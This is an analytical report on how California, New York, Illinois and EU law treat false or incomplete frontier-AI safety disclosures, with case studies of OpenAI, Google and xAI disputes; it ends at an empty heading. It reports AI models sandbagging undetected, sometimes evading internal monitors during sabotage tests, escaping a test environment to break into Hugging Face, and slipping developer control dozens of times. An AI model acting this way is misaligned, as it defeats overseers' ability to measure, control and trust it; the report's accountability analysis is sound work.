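California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires OpenAI to publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments whenever it releases a new frontier model, though the company can keep what it tells private investors confidential. New York and Illinois have passed similarly worded laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union's AI Act regulates the same developers. All of these laws penalize some false statements, but the state laws leave out many others, including most false statements about training compute.

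### What a California report must contain

SB 53 applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It places extra duties on large frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarize the catastrophic-risk assessments they carried out under their frameworks, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else they did to follow their frameworks.

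Training compute is not on the list of required disclosures, although it determines whether the law applies. A developer also doesn't have to name the checkpoint it tested, describe the test harness or report the number of attempts. The legislature seems to have noticed part of the problem, because it told the state's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and to consider whether people outside a company can verify that a model is covered.

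A large developer's own framework largely determines which test results it must summarize. If the developer commits to one cyber evaluation in the framework but runs three, it can argue that only the one it committed to belongs in the report. The framework must also explain how the developer decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report, so each company sets its own standard. A month of further training could raise a model's score on a dangerous task without requiring a new report.

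### The prohibitions and their limits

Section 22757.12(e) of SB 53 prohibits any frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk. It also prohibits such statements about how a developer implements and complies with its framework, but only for large developers. Both prohibitions extend beyond the documents the law requires, so an executive's false claim in an interview could be a violation, as could one in a system card.

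Catastrophic risk here means only the risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of a few specific things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

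A false claim about compute or a benchmark may be legal or illegal under SB 53, depending on what the developer uses the number to show. The examples in this table are invented.

| False statement | Do California's prohibitions cover it? |
|---|---|
| A developer advertises 90% on a coding benchmark; the real score was 81%. | Probably not, because the claim is about the quality of the product. |
| A developer says its model solved 5% of a set of hacking tasks and so cannot attack a power grid; it solved 30%. | Yes, because the score supports a claim about catastrophic risk. |
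| A developer reports 8 × 10²⁵ operations of training compute; its logs add up to 1.3 × 10²⁶. | Probably not, if it draws no conclusion about risk. |
| A large developer gives the same false figure to explain why its framework did not require a full round of tests. | Yes, because the claim is about compliance with the framework. |
| A developer says it trained only on licensed books; it also used pirated copies. | No. |

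A developer can't escape the law by understating its compute, because coverage depends on the true amount. If the compute recorded in the logs totals 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, the model is a frontier model whatever the developer announced. A large developer that released it without publishing a transparency report has broken the law, and the Attorney General would not have to prove that the false figure concerned catastrophic risk.

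The legislature did not define "materially" or specify whose decision counts. A court would probably borrow from the older legal tests of materiality, and could take some guidance from the legislature's stated purpose of giving accurate information to both the government and the public. But these audiences can disagree about what is important. The difference between scores of 18% and 22% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting would not matter to most Californians, but it might lead a biosecurity official to ask for more tests.

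The prohibitions apply only to statements, so they cover half-truths but not pure omissions, much like Rule 10b-5 after *Macquarie*. However, SB 53 separately penalizes a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", and a report that leaves out the result of a required assessment is not compliant. The Attorney General could therefore pursue the omission without having to show that the missing result was material.

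That route is open only if the law required the developer to disclose the result. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), justifies the reports partly by pointing to tobacco companies, which concealed what they knew about smoking and lung cancer. A developer could still conceal an alarming result in much the same way without breaking the reporting rule or the prohibitions, if it ran the experiment outside its framework and made no public claim that the result contradicts.

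### The good-faith exception

The good-faith exception applies to both prohibitions, but an honest developer can't rely on it if its statement was unreasonable. That makes the standard close to negligence, which is stricter than Rule 10b-5 and more lenient than Section 11.

Dozens of people can contribute to a system card, so it may be difficult to decide whose good faith matters. Suppose the person writing the cyber section copies a score from a spreadsheet, not knowing that a colleague has a newer and higher one. She has acted in good faith, but whether the company acted reasonably would depend partly on whether it had a procedure for confirming final scores with the people who ran the tests. The statute doesn't assign the burden of proof, though courts often place it on the party claiming an exception.

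The exception covers only the prohibitions on false and misleading statements. A developer that honestly forgets to include a required result in its report has no equivalent defence in the text, although the court could consider its honesty when setting the penalty. This gives the Attorney General an incentive to argue that a report containing a wrong result is non-compliant because the true result is missing, which would avoid the exception. A court might well reject that argument, because it would leave few cases for the exception to cover.

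Legislators added the exception after the Assembly committee first approved the bill 10–0. They were responding to opponents, including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress. Anthropic supported the bill. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030. The resulting law relies heavily on developers' own statements and excuses more inaccuracies in them than the earlier bill did.

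### Redactions and penalties in California

A developer that redacts a published document, for instance to protect a trade secret or comply with another law, must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the need for secrecy allows. It must also keep the unredacted version for five years. An investigator who obtains that version can compare it with the published one.

Redaction can make a true sentence misleading. Suppose the original reads "The March checkpoint of the model scored 18%" and the developer blacks out "The March checkpoint of". Readers will think the model they can use scored 18%. The developer would have to explain why it needed to hide the checkpoint, and even a good explanation might not excuse the false impression. It could avoid the problem by adding that the score came from an earlier version, without naming the month.

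Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged about $1 million every eight minutes. The legislature did not specify how to count violations, so a false sentence that appears in a system card, a blog post and a speech might count as one violation or three.

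The penalty provision in SB 53 applies only to large frontier developers. A company with $400 million in revenue that has trained a frontier model must still obey the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, but the law sets no fine if that company breaks it.

### New York dropped the word "omissions"

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally went further. The version the governor first signed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), barred large developers from knowingly making "false or materially misleading statements or omissions" in or about the documents it required. The governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's bill-tracking page *New York Senate Bill 8828*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the original provisions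 and replaced them with prohibitions that are almost identical to California's and do not include the word "omissions".

| | Version first signed | After the March 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| State of mind | The developer must act knowingly. | The state need not prove knowledge, but the good-faith exception applies. |
| False statements | Any false statement counts, even a minor one. | The statement must be materially false or misleading. |
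| Omissions | The ban names them. | The ban does not mention them. |
| Where the statement appears | In or about documents the law requires | Anywhere, if it concerns catastrophic risk, its management or, for large developers, the framework |
| Test records | Detailed enough for others to repeat the procedure | No equivalent duty |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

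The amendment strengthened the law in some respects, though it weakened it in others. A large developer that published a false result because nobody checked a spreadsheet would not have violated the original ban, because it did not know the result was false. It could violate the amended ban if a reasonable developer would have checked. The amended ban also covers interviews and blog posts that are unrelated to any required document.

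The amended law partly makes up for deleting "omissions" by requiring large developers to publish summaries of their test results, as California does. The original required them to publish a safety protocol and keep the test results on file. A developer that leaves a required result out of its public report can still face a penalty for publishing a non-compliant document. But New York can no longer directly punish a developer for knowingly making a misleading omission when no rule specifically required it to include the omitted fact.

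The loss of the record-keeping duty may matter more. The original law required a developer to record its tests and results in enough detail for a third party to replicate the procedure, where reasonably possible, and to keep the records for as long as it deployed the model plus five years. Those records would have shown an investigator which checkpoint the developer tested and how. The amended law requires the developer to keep unredacted copies of published documents, but these won't identify the checkpoint if the developer left it out of the original document.

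New York could restore some of this by regulation. The amended act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can adopt rules and consider additional reporting requirements. The office might, for example, require developers to report training compute or identify which model version produced each score. The act already fines developers $1,000 a day for false information in a separate disclosure statement until they correct it, but that statement covers the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, not how it trained or tested a model.

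The amendment also follows California in how it handles redactions, in leaving enforcement to the Attorney General, and in fining only large developers for breaking the bans. It delays enforcement until January 2027, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, so no case has yet tested the wording of either version.

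### Illinois and penalties across three states

Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the bill's engrossed text as the state Senate passed it, has the same prohibitions, good-faith exception and grounds for redaction as California's law. The maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and only the Attorney General can enforce them, according to *IL AI Safety Measures Act*, a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft.

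The engrossed text adds a requirement that large developers provide the summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". This would make it easier to compare hundreds of reports automatically. But developers could still report false figures in this format, and the text does not specify fields for the checkpoint or the number of attempts.

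Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large developers must file disclosure statements with the state from January 2027, and must publish a framework and undergo independent audits from January 2028. During 2027, a developer may still have a framework because California requires one. Illinois bans false statements about a developer's "frontier AI framework", and the engrossed text defines that term without specifying which state's law must have required the framework. A false claim about following a framework written for California could therefore violate Illinois law too.

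From 2027, a developer that publishes one false sentence nationally could face lawsuits from California, New York and Illinois. If each state counts the sentence as a single first violation, the maximum combined penalty is $3 million. A later false statement could bring penalties of up to $7 million, because the limit rises to $3 million in New York and Illinois but stays at $1 million in California. The three attorneys general could also disagree about whether the same sentence was material.

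### Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in the EU

European regulators can demand the compute figure that American state laws don't require. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 52 requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that threshold or of learning that it will. The notification must include the information needed to show that the model qualifies.

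Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that covers the compute used in training and the results of evaluations. Developers must give this documentation on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. They must also publish a summary of their training data, but they do not have to publish the compute figure. Because that figure is often an estimate, the Commission's guidelines allow a margin of error.

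Article 91 lets the Commission request this documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its purpose, the information wanted, the deadline and the possible fines. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

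The word "incomplete" in the EU AI Act covers omissions that the American prohibitions do not. If the Commission asks for every result from a cyber evaluation and the developer sends only its most favorable run, the developer can face a fine even if it wrote nothing false. The Act has no separate good-faith exception, but it fines only intentional or negligent conduct, so a developer that took reasonable care should not be fined for supplying incorrect information.

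Article 101 of the EU AI Act may not cover a misleading system card that a developer only publishes on its website. The article mentions misleading information in the same clause as requests under Article 91, which suggests that it means information given to the Commission. A developer that sent the same card in reply to a request would clearly risk a fine. If it had only published the card, the Commission might need to rely on a breach of another duty, such as the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks. A developer that avoided notification by understating its compute would have breached Article 52, and the Commission could fine it for that without showing that anyone relied on the number.

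Article 101 requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of an infringement and to keep the fine proportionate. Although the article doesn't use the word "material", these requirements should protect a developer that makes a trivial error. The Commission may decide not to fine the developer, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce a fine it considers excessive. Article 91 also limits what officials can request, so most of the information they receive should have some relevance to compliance.

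In California, the Attorney General must prove that a statement was materially false or misleading before the court can impose any penalty for it. In the EU, the Commission can establish an infringement first and then consider its importance when setting the fine. A developer can invoke proportionality to argue that a trivial mistake warrants a smaller fine, but the EU text contains no materiality defence.

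In 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million under a similarly worded merger rule. While seeking approval to buy WhatsApp in 2014, Facebook had told officials that it could not reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. The Commission found that this was technically possible at the time and that Facebook staff knew it. It imposed the fine even though it said the false information had not affected its approval of the purchase. An AI developer that gives the Commission a wrong compute figure therefore probably could not avoid a fine by showing that the correct figure would have led to the same result.

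### One misleading score under every test

A hypothetical developer has well over $500 million in revenue. Its framework requires extra safeguards if a model scores 25% or more on a cyber evaluation. Its system card reports a score of 18% but omits that this came from an early checkpoint. The final model scored 27%, and the developer released it without the safeguards.

In one version, the people who wrote the system card know about the 27% result. In the other, an automated test produced that result the night before the release, and nobody at the company has looked at it. In both versions, the writers know that the 18% came from an early checkpoint. The table treats all the laws as if they were already in force and includes the original New York wording.

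| Law | The developer knows about the 27% | The developer is unaware of the 27% |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York as amended, and Illinois | Very likely a violation. The card misleads readers about how the developer manages cyber risk, and the developer cannot claim good faith. | Probably a violation, unless it was honest and reasonable to print the early score without saying so. |
| New York as first signed | Very likely a violation, with a maximum penalty of $10 million instead of $1 million. | Uncertain. The authors did not know the true score, but they knowingly left out the checkpoint. |
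| EU AI Act, Article 101 | A fine is possible if the developer gives the Commission the 18% in reply to a request. | A fine is still possible if the developer was negligent in not checking. |
| Rule 10b-5 | Investors have a case if the safeguards would have seriously affected the business, for example by delaying its main product. | Investors would also have to show that the authors hid the checkpoint deliberately or recklessly. |
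| Section 11 | The company is liable if the score is in its registration statement and is material to investors. | The same, because the company's knowledge is irrelevant. |
| Section 5 of the FTC Act | Deceptive if the developer uses the score to sell the model and it is likely to affect customers' choices. | The same, because the FTC need not prove intent. |
| 18 U.S.C. 1001 | A possible crime if the developer gives the card to a federal agency and the score could influence its decision. | Hard to prosecute, because the government must prove that the authors knew the statement was false. |
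| False Claims Act | A strong case if a federal agency pays for the model and would have refused had it known about the missing safeguards. | Possible only if the developer was deliberately ignorant or reckless. |

The developer might argue that the difference between the two scores could be due to chance. If the evaluation has 100 tasks, two equally capable checkpoints would differ by nine points or more about 15% of the time. That could help the developer argue that the early checkpoint was a fair stand-in for the released model. It would not explain why the developer left the substitution out of the card or ignored a framework that required safeguards based on the score itself.

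California and New York would also have a simpler case than the one about the misleading score. Both states penalize a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework, and the good-faith exception does not cover that violation. If the framework requires safeguards whenever a model scores 25%, the developer violated it even if nobody had seen the 27% score. The developer would have a better defence if the framework required safeguards only once the company "determines" that a model has reached 25%, because it had made no such determination.

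The 25% threshold also makes it easier to argue that the misleading score was material, because the developer itself had decided that a result above 25% required action. If its framework had promised only "appropriate safeguards as cyber capabilities increase", the Attorney General would need experts to explain why the difference between 18% and 27% mattered, and the developer could respond with its own experts. A company that wants to limit its legal risk therefore has a reason to keep numbers out of its framework, even though precise thresholds make it much easier to check whether it keeps its promises.

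## What comparing published documents reveals

Outsiders can check some of a developer's promises without access to the model or the company's records by comparing its framework with the system cards it publishes later. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, used this method to accuse OpenAI of breaking California's law in February 2026 and again in September. OpenAI denies both accusations.

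### Matching promises to system cards

The reader first lists each promise in the framework and any words that limit it. They then look in each system card for the passage where the developer reports on that promise, and note what is missing. Some promises are much easier to check than others, as these examples from OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* show.

| What OpenAI promises | What an outsider can check |
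|---|---|
| It reviews the risk tiers for each category before accepting the risk that remains. | Whether a tier appears in public. The review itself happens inside the company. |
| It estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable". | Very little, because OpenAI decides when this is practicable. |
| It publishes details of its assessments in system cards "or in other reporting" when a model launches. | Whether any details were public on the launch date. |
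| It publishes material changes to the framework, with reasons, within 30 days. | The date, the reasons and the new text, if someone kept the old one. |

Earlier versions of system cards matter too, because developers edit the cards after publication. According to the change log in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company removed a chart comparing models on 9 September. On 22 September it revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had misconfigured the evaluation. The log doesn't include the chart or the old scores, so a reader needs an archived copy to see how much changed. Without the log, only an archived copy would show that the card had changed at all.

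Two documents can also give different numbers without either being wrong. OpenAI warns in the Astra card that its scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch. If GPT-5.6 Sol has one score in July and another in September, the difference may come from an update to the model.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the misalignment safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) defines High as the ability to remove bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyber operations, for instance by automating entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all of OpenAI's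 three cyber tests.

The dispute is about which safeguards that rating required. Fortune (2026) describes one set as protections against misalignment in large-scale internal use, meant to catch a model that deceives its developer or hides what it can do. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the Midas Project argued that the Preparedness Framework required these safeguards for a model rated High in cybersecurity, and that OpenAI appeared not to have put them in place before the release.

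OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it admitted the wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a High cyber rating occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It added that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in tests and that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group agreed.

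OpenAI had already given this interpretation in the system card, where it wrote that it had "recently realized" that readers could take the framework to require the safeguards regardless of autonomy. The admission is awkward because the company announced the narrower meaning on the day it released the first model to which the rule applied. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the text did not look ambiguous to him. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's own account of the case, by Gallagher, reports that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, who both write about AI safety, reached the same conclusion.

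Even if OpenAI's interpretation is right, the outcome depends on an ability that the company cannot measure well. OpenAI acknowledged in the card that it had no robust evaluation or threshold for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a test of command-line tasks. It also reported in the card that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had seen the model make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. The model was still finding new results after processing 50 million tokens, the fragments of text that it reads and writes. This looks like evidence of long-range autonomy, although the center's experts were working with the model and OpenAI did not report how often they stepped in.

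OpenAI also treated uncertainty differently in the two halves of its argument. It assumed the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule this out, but assumed the model lacked long-range autonomy even though it could not properly measure it. The second assumption may have been correct, but it was less cautious, and it meant the company did not have to apply the safeguards.

As partial protection, OpenAI had been monitoring internally deployed models for five months, and it believed the results pointed to a low tendency towards misalignment. But the monitoring took place after the model had acted, and OpenAI conceded that it would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report its framework calls for.

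The stronger part of the complaint is that OpenAI failed to follow its own framework. The good-faith exception doesn't cover that, so the case would depend on what the framework meant. A preliminary question is whether the Preparedness Framework was the document that California's law made binding. OpenAI published the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote for that purpose, only on 28 May. However, in its reply as Nolan reports it, OpenAI addressed the wording and did not claim that the older framework fell outside the law.

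The case that OpenAI made a misleading statement is weaker. OpenAI wrote in the card's introduction that the High rating was "activating the associated safeguards", and someone who read only that phrase might assume it covered safeguards against misalignment. But the next sentences are about stopping malicious users, and OpenAI discussed its interpretation of the misalignment rule later in the card.

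OpenAI promised to clarify the wording in a later version of the Preparedness Framework. Fortune reports that safety experts raised the same question again in July, after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In the Astra card from September, OpenAI writes that the framework requires safeguards for internal use because of Astra's cyber capabilities and its ability to act autonomously. This is consistent with OpenAI's interpretation, but it is only weak evidence of what the rule meant in February, because OpenAI wrote it seven months into the dispute.

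### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's second complaint concerns the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* had described tiers 1 to 3 for dangerous capabilities. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that none of the three cards assigned a model to a tier. The Midas Project was most concerned about the missing assessment for loss of control, the risk that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

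OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law. It said that it had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which "remains the foundation" of its approach, and that the newer document explains how its practices align with regulation. OpenAI (2026) had already described the relationship between the two documents in much the same way when it published the newer one in May. But OpenAI also states in the newer document that this is its frontier AI framework under California law, which makes it hard to dismiss the tiers as mere explanation.

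A reader can work out some of the tiers from published definitions and ratings. Tier 2 for cyber attacks has almost the same definition as High in the Preparedness Framework, and Tier 3 closely matches the higher rating, Critical. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and its earlier card for the preview both treat all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cyber, so they belong in Tier 2. Astra reached Critical, so it belongs in Tier 3. The framework has no table of tiers for harmful manipulation, which covers uses such as election interference, so OpenAI had no defined tiers to assign in that category.

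The main gap is loss of control. The Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no category for it, although the framework does cover AI self-improvement, which is one way people could lose control. OpenAI found that none of the GPT-5.6 models reached High for self-improvement, but that finding doesn't cover deception or evasion of monitoring, which are central to the loss-of-control tiers.

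A Tier 2 model performs roughly as well as a human expert on long, complex tasks and can "reliably evade detection" across a variety of evaluation methods, including monitoring of its written reasoning. In the overview of the Astra card, OpenAI reports that the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. It could also "sometimes" get past the company's internal monitors when asked to carry out certain acts of sabotage. To assign Astra a tier, OpenAI would have had to judge whether that is reliable enough for Tier 2, and the overview doesn't settle the question.

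OpenAI did disclose that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reported that Astra had received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. But without a tier, readers can't tell what level of risk OpenAI thought these findings represented under the framework it wrote for California.

Whether the omission broke the law depends partly on what OpenAI did internally. If it assigned a loss-of-control tier and kept it out of its public reports, it may have omitted the result of an assessment that California requires it to summarize. If it never assigned a tier, it may have failed to follow its framework, in which it says it reviews the tiers for each category before accepting a risk.

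OpenAI has reasonable answers to both complaints. It promised to use tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", it called the loss-of-control tiers exploratory except where they concern self-improvement, and it did not promise to publish a tier for every model. These qualifications make the second complaint weaker than the first, but OpenAI would still have to identify a public summary of how it assessed loss of control. If a court treated each of the three releases as a violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

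The missing tiers are hard to present as a misleading statement, because OpenAI told readers which framework it had used and the complaint does not accuse it of claiming to have assigned tiers when it hadn't. OpenAI's statement that it was complying with the law is easier to challenge as misleading, though OpenAI could invoke the good-faith exception by arguing that it had read its own text reasonably.

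OpenAI does not appear to have added the tiers since. Its change log for the Astra card up to 29 September mentions none. On 24 November, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed eight recent updates. None was titled as a report under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, though one of them could still contain a tier.

### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, but over a different failure. In February, the Attorney General's office had told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws and could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' report on the suit, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered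 the public* (2026), mentions neither GPT-5.3-Codex nor the missing tiers.

The suit makes two claims, public nuisance and breach of California's Unfair Competition Law, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The second claim alleges, among other things, that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its model development and testing. That law prohibits "unlawful" business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so the state could in principle use it to enforce duties in other statutes. The state seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant, far below the $1 million maximum under SB 53, although the number of violations could be much larger.

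No court has ruled on any of this. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appeared to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

### Late reports and missed thresholds

When a developer publishes its report after releasing a model, people use the model without the information they need to judge its risks. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 and published a short model card, its name for a system card, about three weeks later. Google explained the delay by saying the release was experimental. No American law required the report at the time, so the delay could breach only a voluntary commitment. A developer might still try the same explanation under California's law, which doesn't count access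 given mainly for developing or evaluating a model as deployment.

In February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini 3 spends longer reasoning about a problem. The new version scored 84.6% on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, while Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework commits it to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher writes that when the Midas Project asked whether Google had published any, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had carried out further safety evaluations.

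A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model all along. That is plausible, but the higher scores don't prove it, because a model can also score higher by using more computation on each answer.

If it had, the spokesperson's first answer was false, and the public had used an undocumented model for seven days. If it hadn't, the rise in performance was arguably enough to call for new evaluations under Google's own wording. However, the promise Gallagher quotes is to run evaluations, not to publish them, and Google says it ran some.

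Numerical thresholds leave less room for argument. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. One week later, before California's law took effect, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. The company justified the release by saying the threshold did not apply to a coding model. Gallagher objects that loss of control is arguably a greater danger when a model acts by itself, as coding models often do.

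xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but it must be the rate of lying, since she places it just below the threshold. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone could move such a score by about three percentage points in either direction. The model passed, but the result is weak evidence that its true rate is below 50%.

### Scoring many documents at once

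Researchers can estimate how common disclosure gaps are by applying one checklist to many companies. Complaints are poor evidence of this because they tend to focus on conspicuous cases. The average score in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index was 40 out of 100, with IBM scoring 95 and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. Some of the nondisclosure is evidently a choice, since IBM disclosed nearly everything on the list.

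*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) graded the safety commitments in 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on how other safety-critical industries manage risk. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practice from every framework would have scored only 52%, so much of what the criteria cover is missing from all of them. The most common gaps included having no numerical limit on acceptable risk and no capability thresholds at which the company would pause development.

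These grades do not measure compliance, since a vague framework scores badly but is easy to comply with. Gallagher makes a similar criticism of Anthropic, which published a separate framework for California's law that she considers much thinner than its voluntary policy. She argues that an auditor who checked Anthropic against the legal framework would probably find that it had complied, because the company designed that framework to be easy to satisfy.

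Checklists can also cover how developers report individual tests. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society to develop STREAM, a standard for reporting evaluations of chemical and biological risk. A developer that follows it explains why a test is relevant to a real threat, how it built and graded the test, which model it tested and with what tools, how well people did on the same questions, and how the results led to its conclusion. A report can meet the standard even if the results are alarming.

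In its card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI answers several of these questions. It reports that its test of laboratory troubleshooting had 108 questions, and that 19 scientists with doctorates took it and had a median score of 42%, which no model matched. It also explains that it counts refusals as successes when judging whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, so that refusing doesn't make a model look less capable than it is.

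The card describes the cyber tests in enough detail for a reader to find weaknesses in them. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can break into web applications, but OpenAI ran only 34 of the 40 challenges because of technical problems. The model's score on all 40 could have been anywhere from about 77% to 92%, depending on how it did on the other six.

For another set of hacking challenges, OpenAI made 16 attempts at each and reported success within 12 attempts "over the best set of rollouts". If this means that it picked the most successful 12 of the 16, the result is the success rate for 16 attempts. A model that solves a challenge 5% of the time has a 46% chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts and a 56% chance in 16. This would overstate the model's hacking ability, so it would not make the model look safer than it was.

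OpenAI also disclosed that it had tested its safeguards with different models from the one it was about to release. Experts spent 3,526 hours trying to defeat a system that monitors conversations for dangerous cyber content, using versions from GPT-5.2-thinking to GPT-5.2-Codex. The company expected this to make little difference, and readers can question that assumption because OpenAI named the versions.

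### False figures and unreported tests

Comparing documents cannot show whether a published figure is true. OpenAI corrected its original HealthBench scores for Astra after 19 days, but a reader who compared those scores with every promise in the company's frameworks would not have noticed the misconfigured test. Contradictions between documents can reveal that something is wrong, but they won't appear if a developer makes the same mistake in every document.

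It is equally hard to tell whether a developer ran a test and left it out. OpenAI's public documents would look the same whether the company never assigned Astra a loss-of-control tier or assigned one and reported it only to European regulators.

A system card that matches its framework doesn't prove that the developer judged its model honestly. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety policy, has written that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions as a result. But if a developer did give in to such pressure, it would report in its system card that the model was below the framework's capability threshold. The framework wouldn't require extra safeguards for such a model, so the two documents would still match.

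According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state says OpenAI told the Attorney General's office during its investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, which is more than the company had disclosed publicly.

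## What independent re-testing shows about evaluation claims

Outsiders can check some published scores by running the evaluation again. In April 2025 the research institute Epoch AI tested OpenAI's model o3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and got a score of about 10%. OpenAI had announced a score of more than 25% four months earlier. Epoch tested a different version of o3 on a different selection of problems, so the gap does not prove that OpenAI's claim was false. In most public disputes over AI scores, it is similarly hard to work out which difference in the test produced the difference in the result.

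### What a repeat test must hold fixed

A fair repeat uses the same model under the same conditions. These seven conditions can all change a score.

| What must stay the same | How a change can move the score |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The developer may have made the released version cheaper to run than the one it tested. |
| Harness | A model that can keep its earlier reasoning may solve long tasks that it would otherwise fail. |
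| Prompts | An instruction not to exploit bugs may stop the model from passing a task that way. |
| Attempts | One tester counts the first answer and another counts the best of ten. |
| Compute budget | A model may fail because it ran out of time to think. |
| Scoring | Testers may disagree about whether cheating counts as success, or the answer key may be wrong. |
| Task set | A newer edition of the benchmark may contain harder problems. |

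Epoch AI publishes enough detail for others to copy most of its current set-up. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the exact prompt and the limits on each run. The model must submit an answer once it has used 660,000 tokens, and the run ends at 1,000,000. But Epoch has made only 12 of the 338 problems public, so hardly anyone else can repeat the full test.

Errors in a benchmark can distort scores even when everyone reports them honestly. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed another 12, together 42% of the original 350. Scores rose across the board while the ranking of models stayed similar, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026). A developer that accurately quoted a score from May would therefore have understated its model's ability.

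### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

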